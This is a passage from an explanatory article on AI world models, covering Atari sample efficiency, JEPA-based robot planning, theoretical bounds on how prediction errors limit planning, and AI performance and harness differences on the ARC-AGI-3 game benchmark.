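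### Two hours of Atari

Those scores come from a test called Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. *JEDI* (2026) gives the formula that puts the games on a common scale:

score = (agent − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

Random button-pressing therefore scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. EfficientZero V2 has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and its developers call this superhuman performance. Scores on individual games vary enormously.

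| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Share of human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 743% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 | 19% |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,720 | 185 | 10% |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,388 | 1,197 | 6% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
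| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

Two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, contribute about two fifths of the total used to calculate the average. The agent did worse than the person in 11 of the 26 games.

Many of the worst results are in games where points are hard to find. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. An agent that has never got across has no examples of a reward, so its model can't predict one, and skill at planning doesn't help much. Several weaker agents scored above 20 after the same amount of play, presumably because they happened to get across early.

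People explore these games using what they already know about roads, keys and enemies. Programs lack this knowledge, but rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar states can partly make up for it. The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering cites Agent57, which used such rewards to beat the human reference score on all 57 games of a larger Atari test, though it needed more than two hours of play.

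More recent agents haven't closed the gap. An agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scores 1,183 on Alien and 158 on Amidar, below EfficientZero V2 on both. Researchers have instead made progress on generality. In *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), a single model learned all 26 games and averaged 110% of the human score. Separate models for each game averaged 114% but used twice as much storage.

An agent called BBF also learns from two hours of play, but without planning in a learned model. It averages 2.25, almost as much as EfficientZero V2, by using a larger network and training on its stored experience more often. On Chopper Command it scores 7,549, slightly more than the person. The Atari results are therefore good evidence that extra computation can replace a lot of real play, but weaker evidence that the computation has to be used for planning in a learned model.

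Byrnes has a more basic objection to calling these agents sample efficient. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, learned by playing 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting. He would still count all 40 million games, because the system needed that much practice to play well.

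He is right if the aim is to compare learning algorithms. At 32 imagined states per search, 100,000 decisions take 3.2 million imagined states, not counting searches over old experience. A person would have to imagine more than 400 states a second to match that during two hours of Atari. But if real experience is the scarce resource, as it is for a robot, the number of real attempts matters and the saving is genuine.

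### Planning towards a picture

Dreamer and EfficientZero need a reward to define their goal. A robot in a kitchen rarely gets one, but a person can show it a picture of the result they want.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, describes a world model that works this way. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA encodes the present and the future and learns to predict the future's code from the present's, instead of predicting the next image. If a tree is moving in the wind, the code can leave out the position of each leaf, which is unpredictable and not needed for planning.

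Meta's researchers trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the codes for the hidden parts. They froze the encoder and trained a smaller predictor on 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the code for the current image, the arm's position and a proposed movement, this model predicts the code for the next image. The robot videos included failed attempts and had no task labels.

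To choose a movement a, the robot encodes the goal picture and looks for the movement whose predicted result is closest to it:

minimise |predicted code after a − code of the goal picture|

The search starts with 800 random movements, keeps the best, draws 800 more from around them and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again. Changing the goal requires a new picture of it but no retraining.

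The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and did the same with a box 65% of the time. Octo, a robot policy that learned by imitation, succeeded 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates whole video frames, but it took far longer over each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task.

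These percentages are rough because there were so few attempts. For pick-and-place, the robot also had the help of two intermediate pictures, one of the object in its grip and another of the object near its destination. Without them, making the scene look more like the final picture at each step wouldn't work, because the arm has to go to the object first, even if that makes the scene look less like the goal.

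*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate pictures. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, and the training data covers 12 kinds of robot and 15,022 hours of video. Given only a picture of the final result, a real arm grasped an object 67% of the time, lifted one 50% of the time and completed pick-and-place 27% of the time. A leading imitation-trained model, π0.5, completed pick-and-place 53% of the time but never lifted an object when told to. The comparison is loose because π0.5 takes its instructions in words rather than as a picture.

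The team also measured how these abilities depend on training computation, using a simulated kitchen:

| Ability | Training FLOP at which it appears |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a target | about 10^20 |
| Moving it while holding an object | about 3 × 10^20 |
| Getting around an obstacle | 10^21 to 10^22 |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10^22 |

More computation alone did not get the arm around the obstacle. Models trained to predict only two steps ahead improved erratically with size, because small errors build up over a longer plan. When Zholus and colleagues ended the training with ten-step rollouts, performance rose steadily with computation. A formula they fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

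These training runs are small compared with those for language models. The largest used 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a ten-thousandth as much as GPT-6 Astra, so it is too early to conclude from a 27% success rate that the approach doesn't work. But the fitted formula suggests that the models are already close to the lowest error they can reach with their current data and training method, so a much larger model might not do much better without more robot data.

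V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA implement only part of what LeCun has proposed. According to *VJEPA* (2026), he wants a hierarchy of models that predict at several timescales, so that an agent could plan a journey without planning each muscle movement. Both robot systems plan at a single level. Their predictors also return one future for each action, even when several are possible. Some versions predict a range of futures, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that researchers have tested one such design only in theory and toy experiments.

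Other researchers use the encoder without the search. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) jointly trains a network that predicts the future and one that chooses actions, on top of a frozen V-JEPA encoder. So a good representation of video is useful even to a robot that doesn't compare imagined futures before it moves.

### Whether language models already have a world model

LeCun thinks language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. In his view, they handle sequences of symbols well but don't understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta after 12 years to found AMI, which is building world models instead and has reportedly raised a $1 billion seed round.

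Language models learn something about the world from text. *LaGO* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers used a simple linear formula to recover places and dates from a language model's internal activity. In another experiment, a model trained on sequences represented future states of the environment that the sequences described. But a world model also has to predict how actions change the environment's state.

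Some systems use a language model to make such predictions directly. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes AI research experiments and another, whose weights stay fixed, predicts their results from records of earlier experiments. The system then runs a few of the most promising experiments and adds the results to the records. This loop is much like DreamerV3's, but it uses text instead of encoded images.

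In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't be good at many different goals without having learned how its environment works.

Their agent is a policy that can pursue different goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error of this estimate is at most:

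√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof offers the agent choices that amount to bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with some unknown probability. Its goal is to push the door 50 times and have it open either at most 20 times or more than 20 times, and it must commit to one of these beforehand. A competent robot picks the likelier one, so its choice reveals whether the door opens more or less than about 40% of the time. Repeating this with other cut-offs shows where the robot's choice switches, which gives the probability.

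For an event with a probability of one half, an ideal agent that can handle 51 subgoals must have learned that probability to within 0.1. With 201 subgoals, the limit on the error falls to 0.05. An agent that succeeds half as often as an ideal one must still be accurate to within 0.1 if it can handle 101 subgoals. But for an event that happens 1% of the time, the limit at 51 subgoals is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable and have learned almost nothing about how likely the event is.

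The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many goals over many steps, not to an agent with a single skill, such as the fielder who only follows a rule for catching balls. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't have learned any of these probabilities.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model. The model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

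The original theorem covers only finite environments that the agent can observe completely, which excludes most real-world settings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything. Both results show only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model. The agent might never use that information to plan, and extracting it from a large network might be hard.

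The theorem and LeCun's position are compatible. The theorem applies to agents of any architecture, so a language model that could pursue a wide range of long goals in the physical world would have to contain a model of that world. But no language model has shown that it can do this, so we can't tell from the theorem whether any of them has one. The case that language models have learned a world model is stronger for software, where they already complete tasks that take an expert many hours. An agent that could do this reliably for almost any goal must have learned a good deal about what commands and edits do.

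LeCun claims that predicting text is a poor way to learn an accurate model of the physical world, and that predicting encoded video is a better one. The theorem can't settle this, because it establishes what a general agent must know, but not how much data it takes to learn it. The robot results give LeCun's approach some support, since V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot video after training on internet video. But moving cups and boxes is still far from the general competence he is aiming for.

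According to the essay that Byrnes was answering, language models still lack imagined practice. Their reinforcement learning mostly uses real attempts at problems, with no learned model to practise in. One commenter replied that this may hardly matter for programming, because running the code gives the exact result, and running a short program usually takes less computation than having a large network predict the result. Imagined practice should help more where real attempts are slow or expensive, as with robots and experiments that train a large model.

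## How prediction errors limit planning

A world model that predicts the next moment almost perfectly can still be too unreliable for planning, because a rollout uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Suppose a model gets the next state right 99% of the time and never recovers once it is wrong. A 10-step rollout has a 90% chance of being right throughout (0.99^10), but a 100-step rollout has a 37% chance.

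Small errors can also build up without any single prediction being badly wrong. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones. They gave it 50 points of an orbit and had it predict the next 50, adding each prediction to the input for the next. It started well, but the error grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. The network had trained only on exact positions, so it had never had to continue from a slightly wrong one. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the positions during training made the predicted orbits much more accurate.

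### The simulation lemma

A result called the simulation lemma limits how much such errors can matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. Suppose that each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and that a discount g makes a reward t steps away count g^t times as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is its expected total of discounted rewards, which can't exceed 1/(1 − g). Let e be the most probability that the model ever puts in the wrong place in a single step. For example, if a door opens 50% of the time and the model predicts 51%, that is an error of 0.01. If the model also gets the rewards right, then for any policy:

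|value in the model − true value| ≤ g × e ÷ (1 − g)^2

The horizon, 1/(1 − g), is squared in the bound because a longer horizon gives the model more steps at which to make errors, and each error can affect more later reward. With e = 0.01 and g = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 0.9 out of a possible 10, which guarantees a fairly good estimate. With the same e and g = 0.99, the horizon is ten times longer and the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 99 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

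The lemma overstates the problem, as Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. It lets the model misplace another 1% of the total probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. In fact, at least (1 − e)^t of the probability is still in the right place after t steps. Using this, they proved a tighter bound:

1 ÷ (1 − g) − 1 ÷ (1 − g × (1 − e))

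| Discount g | Largest possible value | Original bound, e = 0.01 | Tight bound, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

DreamerV3 uses the discount in the last row. At that discount, the original bound is over three times the largest possible value, so it rules nothing out. Even the tight bound guarantees an error below a tenth of the maximum only if the model never misplaces more than about 1/3,000 of the probability.

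Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches their bound. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and another gives no reward forever. The model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of moving from the first state to the second. With g = 0.99, the true value of the first state is 100, but its value under the model is 50.

Prediction errors do much less harm in most real tasks than in this example, where the error has the same size and direction at every step, eliminates all later reward and can never be undone. Ordinary errors partly cancel, and many don't matter, such as a millimetre's error in where a cup will end up. But the lemma can understate a planner's loss, because it compares the same policy in the model and in reality, whereas a planner picks whichever policy looks best in the model. The model may overestimate that policy's reward and underestimate the reward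 of the policy that is best in reality, so the planner can lose up to twice the bound.

### Planners favour plans that the model overrates

The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to choose one because of a prediction error. If 512 plans are equally good and their predicted values have independent, normally distributed errors, the chosen plan will typically look about three standard deviations better than it is.

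The harm from prediction errors depends on whether the same errors persist while the planner searches, as Song and Lee (2026) found in *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error*. They rounded some of the internal numbers in trained world models to a few bits, which can reduce the computing resources a robot needs for planning. One of their planners, like V-JEPA 2's, narrows its search in rounds, using six rounds of 512 action sequences each. Ordinary rounding always makes the same error on the same input, so a plan that benefits from the error looks just as good in the next round, and the search drifts towards similar plans.

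Song and Lee compared ordinary rounding with rounding up or down at random, making a new random draw in each round of planning and applying it to all the candidates. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the model's one-step error was 0.22 with ordinary rounding and 0.39 with random rounding. Yet ordinary rounding lowered the success rate by 37.8 percentage points, and random rounding lowered it by only 7.8. In a peg-insertion task, ordinary rounding lowered a larger model's success rate by 98.9 points, and random rounding lowered it by 4.4.

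When the researchers reused one random draw instead of drawing a new one each time, 70 to 130% of the drift returned. This is good evidence that the drift came from the persistence of the errors rather than their size. Random rounding helped less on another set of tasks, which included simulated running and walking, and in one case it made the results worse.

Errors from imperfect training should persist in the same way, since an ordinary network always gives the same output for the same input. Song and Lee didn't test those errors, but their results show that one-step accuracy, the easiest thing to measure, can be a poor guide to how well a model will plan.

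### Situations the model has not seen

The lemma's e is the model's largest error anywhere, but developers can measure errors only where they have data. A planner may consider actions that aren't in the data, and a policy reaches new states as it improves. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) kept improving a policy without retraining its world model. The model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it grew more slowly if the model had trained on more data.

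Hansen and Wang (2026) describe these failures in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, which follows the design of Dreamer 4, on video of 200 simulated tasks. In a maze it has never seen, such a model may reproduce the player and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Sometimes its predictions hardly depend on the action. It can also predict impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. The resulting video still looks convincing, so a planner has no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

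Hansen and Wang found three warning signs that a program can compute while the model runs. One is how much the model's predictions vary when it starts from different random noise. Each sign had a correlation of about 0.8 with the error in the predicted video. The researchers then used one of the signs to choose recordings in ten new tasks, targeting situations where the model was likely to fail. The model's predictions for those tasks were at first much worse than repeating the last frame, but became better than that after training on 50 recordings per task.

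Planning improved less, with the new data raising the score from 0.28 to 0.33. Random actions scored 0.12, and the same number of recordings from experts or human players gave 0.36. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the small differences don't mean much. Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data, though they haven't tested this on real robots or on much larger models.

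### Good predictions from the wrong rules

A model can also predict data very accurately without learning the rules behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in systems it had not seen.

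The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the two masses divided by the square of the distance, m₁ × m₂ ÷ r². The network's predictions were poor, although a network that had learned this law, or something equivalent, should have needed few examples to predict forces well. For each of five samples of solar systems, the team used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions. Every sample gave a different, nonsensical formula. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance or the other mass. When the team trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law each time.

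Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. But when they retrained one network to reconstruct the board, it often produced boards that had some squares wrong but allowed the same legal moves. It had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all its original training required.

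This matters for planning because a planner must predict the effects of its actions. A network that continues familiar orbits may not help predict what a spacecraft will do if it fires its engine. The result is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues because the theorem covers agents that can achieve many different goals, and these networks had learned only to continue a sequence.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure on orbits to the way Vafa's team had represented space. The Vafa team's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no built-in information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and varied how many past positions their network received. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well.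 With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough to calculate the planet's speed and direction, but not to fit an ellipse directly.

Liu and colleagues show that a simple prior can steer a network towards the right rule, but they had to know which prior to choose. The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the network that had learned less about forces. The test by Liu and colleagues shows that the force is present in the network's activity. It does not show whether the network would use the force in a new task, which Vafa's team did test.

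### Short rollouts and several models

The simplest remedy is to predict only a short way ahead. Janner and colleagues' model-based policy optimization (MBPO) trains a policy on short rollouts that start from states the agent has actually visited, and DreamerV3 later did the same. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps in the simulator as SAC, a leading method that uses no world model, did after 3 million.

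In a simulated hopping task, MBPO learned best when the rollouts gradually lengthened from 1 step to 15, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps they were too inaccurate to learn from. When the researchers gave SAC as many training updates per real step as MBPO, it learned only slightly faster, so MBPO's improvement came mostly from the model rather than the extra training.

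Worst-case theory is little help in choosing the rollout length. Taken literally, the team's first bound for short rollouts gives a best length of zero, which means not using the model at all. The theory supported using a model only when they included a measurement of how well models predict under new policies. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training of this kind often uses 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one once the model is good enough.

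MBPO also trains several models, each on a different random sample of the data, and picks one at random for each prediction. The models' predictions tend to differ more where data is scarce. A plan that looks good only because of one model's mistake will look worse in the others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), Chua, Calandra and colleagues used such a group of models directly for planning. On a simulated running task, their method needed 8 times less experience than SAC and 125 times less than PPO, another method without a world model. But comparing the models' predictions can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, and models trained on similar data may well share some.

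### Replanning and correcting the model

A planner can also replan often, as V-JEPA 2 does after every movement, so that errors have little time to grow. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) used a planner that looks 25 steps ahead but replans after five. With a one-step error of 0.01, up to 22% of the probability could be in the wrong place by the end of the plan, but at most 5% by the next observation.

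Replanning removes accumulated error but doesn't change the model, so the next plan can repeat the same mistake. Wang and colleagues, most of them at New York University, also correct the model. After every five steps, their system compares what happened with the model's predictions. It then makes one small training update, using the five most recent comparisons, before planning again. This adds only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each replan. The system resets the model to its original state at the start of the next task.

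The correction helped most when the original model was weak. It raised the success rate of a model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single shape being pushed around from 28.1% to 60.8% on that shape, while an uncorrected model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached 43.5%. In unfamiliar mazes, success with one planner rose from 53.3% to 66.0%, or to 78.7% when the updates changed an earlier layer of the network. In a familiar maze, where the model already succeeded more than 80% of the time, the correction made almost no difference.

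Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *GOALPOST* that the correction mostly doesn't improve the model's representation of what each action does. They split the change in the model's predictions into a shift common to all the plans under consideration and a remainder that differed between plans. The planner chooses the plan whose predicted result is closest to the goal, so shifting every prediction by the same amount has the same effect as moving the goal the opposite way.

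On four shapes, correcting the model raised the success rate from 34.1% to 59.5%. Adding only the common shift to the uncorrected model produced 94% of that gain. Applying the rest of the correction without the shift produced no gain, and random shifts of the same size did not help either. Making the updates four times as large left the model's predictions worse than before any correction, yet the success rate was slightly higher than with normal updates.

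The shift doesn't always explain the whole gain. Adding it helped in all 32 settings Zou and colleagues tried, but removing it took away most of the gain in only 18. Still, a robot can evidently get much better at reaching a goal while learning very little about the effects of its actions.

### Taking longer steps

Another way to limit the build-up of errors is to make fewer predictions, each covering more time. This helps only if the model can predict a long step nearly as reliably as a short one. A model that gets each short step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting a hundred in a row right. If it predicted ten long steps covering the same period and got each right 90% of the time, its chance of getting them all right would be slightly lower, at 35%.

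A model may predict a long step fairly well if it leaves out detail. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, trained a stack of models, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below and uses its own, more abstract code. The top model plans towards the final goal, and its predictions become goals for the planner below. In a simulated maze, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. LeCun, who proposed a hierarchy of this kind, is one of the paper's authors.

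Some of that improvement may come from easier search rather than smaller errors. With five possible actions, there are about 10 million different ten-step plans and nearly 100 trillion twenty-step plans. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives both prediction errors and the number of possible plans as reasons for using a hierarchy, and its method reduced the computation needed for planning by up to a factor of three.

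*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) separates model errors from search errors by changing the planner and keeping the model the same. If another planner succeeds with the same model and the same amount of computation, the original failure was a search error. Making the planner hold each decision for longer raised success in ten of thirteen settings, though not all of the increases were statistically significant. Some failures that seem to be caused by a bad world model therefore happen because the planner misses a good plan that the model could have supported.

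### What more data cannot fix

More data can reduce errors that come from missing experience, but some events are unpredictable even with a perfect model. The simplest examples are random events. A perfect model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of one half, but guesses based on it are still wrong about half the time. The error e in the simulation lemma doesn't include these wrong guesses, because it compares the predicted probabilities with the true ones. MBPO treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Each of its models predicts a range of outcomes to allow for chance, and disagreement between the models indicates missing data.

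Chaos limits prediction even when nothing happens by chance. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that an error doubles every D seconds, that the first measurement is off by s, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches L. The forecast then lasts for:

D × log2(L ÷ s) seconds

Suppose a forecast's error starts at 1 millimetre and doubles every second, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 1 metre. Ten doublings multiply the error by about 1,000, so the forecast lasts about ten seconds. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely, to a micrometre, adds only about ten more seconds. A forecast of 100 seconds would require a measurement accurate to about 10^−30 metres, far smaller than a proton.

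When errors only add up, a model with a tenth of the error can predict about ten times as far ahead. In this chaotic system, a tenfold improvement in measurement adds 3.3 seconds to the forecast, however long it already was. A larger network, more training data or a brain with more synapses wouldn't change that. Frequent observation helps much more. A robot that measures the position to the nearest millimetre every second keeps the error within about two millimetres, as long as it can react quickly enough to use each measurement.

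## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

A planner with a slightly wrong world model can correct it as it goes, but someone who picks up an unfamiliar gadget has no model of it and has to build one by pressing buttons. The number of presses this takes directly measures sample efficiency. Since March 2026, a test called ARC-AGI-3 has measured the sample efficiency of people and AI systems on the same tasks.

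### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. AI systems are told in their prompt only that they are playing a game and should try to win, and how to submit a move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so there is no penalty for thinking longer.

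Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later ones combine everything the player has learned so far. The designers kept the general assumptions that Dubey's team had found most useful to players, such as the idea that the screen contains lasting objects. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". To make sure two games were really different, they checked whether a single program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions.

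Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are private, harder, and mostly work differently from the public ones. The foundation tests AI companies' models on 55 of these and keeps the last 55 for its yearly contest.

### The human baseline

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation calls the test 100% solvable by humans because every game met this standard, which doesn't mean a typical person can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the public games that total 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%.

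An AI system gets a score for each level it completes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

"Human actions" is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. A system that takes twice as many gets 25%. The foundation stops a system after five times the median, which would give it 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. The final score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason or run code between them without limit.

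The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it is stricter than the average player's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The foundation changed the scoring in April 2026. It had compared systems with the second-best person on each level, but on at least one level an unlucky early choice could put that result out of reach, so it switched to the median. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient player could make up for one poor level. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

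### From under 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system that finished only the first level of every six-level game, at human pace, would have scored nearly ten times as much. In spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still put both models below 0.5%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and then Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The December results below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

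| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that shows a model each screen, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. When OpenAI looked into Sol's low score, it found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and its brief notes about them, but not its reasoning, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold only about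 40 screens, while a single level can take 50 moves.

OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and had it summarise the record when the record grew too long, as ChatGPT does. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. For Astra, the foundation added a second harness, called the provider adapter, with these features.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected to news reports, including her own outlet's, that compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. She also noted that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best standard score. OpenAI revised five of its published launch metrics after the release, but ARC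 Prize had measured both of these ARC-AGI-3 scores itself.

Constantin is right about the comparison, but her headline is overstated. Sol had scored only 38.3% with much the same memory settings, and on easier games, so most of the difference between that and 99.9% must come from the model. The adapter also contains no advice about the games. A harness that gives such advice can produce misleading scores. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

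The standard harness suits comparisons between companies' models because it gives them all the same conditions, which the foundation thinks a future general AI should be able to cope with. For a comparison with people, the provider's harness seems fairer, because the human testers could remember their earlier moves. François Chollet, who designed the test, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are clear.

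### Rules written as notes and programs

In the standard harness, Astra has to choose what to write down for its next move, and it invented a compact notation for this. In a game called s5i5, the player clicks on controls to turn and stretch coloured mechanisms. One note matched each operation with the cell to click, as in "rotate=(49,18)". Another recorded a plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Other notes recorded where things were and which way they faced.

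Together, these notes serve as a world model. Astra's weights don't change during a game, so everything it learns about the rules goes into text or its temporary reasoning, whereas DreamerV3 stores its world model in network weights.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the combat rules and another for the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra could then search for a good plan in its own copy of the game without using any actions. The human testers had no such tools, so Astra's PRO-LONG results can't be fairly compared with theirs.

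Writing the rules as code avoids the accumulating errors that limit most learned models. ARC-AGI-3 games contain no chance events, so a program with the right rules can predict a hundred steps ahead as reliably as one step ahead. If a rule is wrong, a failed prediction can expose it, and the model can correct that rule without retraining.

Earlier models could also do this when told to. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan their next ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games this way. Some of that score came from reruns, because the team used the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Astra's notes are more impressive in one respect, since it devised them under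 a prompt that didn't mention rules or models.

A much smaller system can use the same approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on one graphics card without internet access. The entry tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Faisal reports that the contest's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

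The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build them. He added that the key question is how robust the ability is, which nobody knows. The gap between Astra's two scores somewhat supports his caution. Its notation was good enough for most levels, but Astra lost more than a third of the points when it had to rely on written notes alone.

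### Fewer actions than people

With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even after the systems learned to win.

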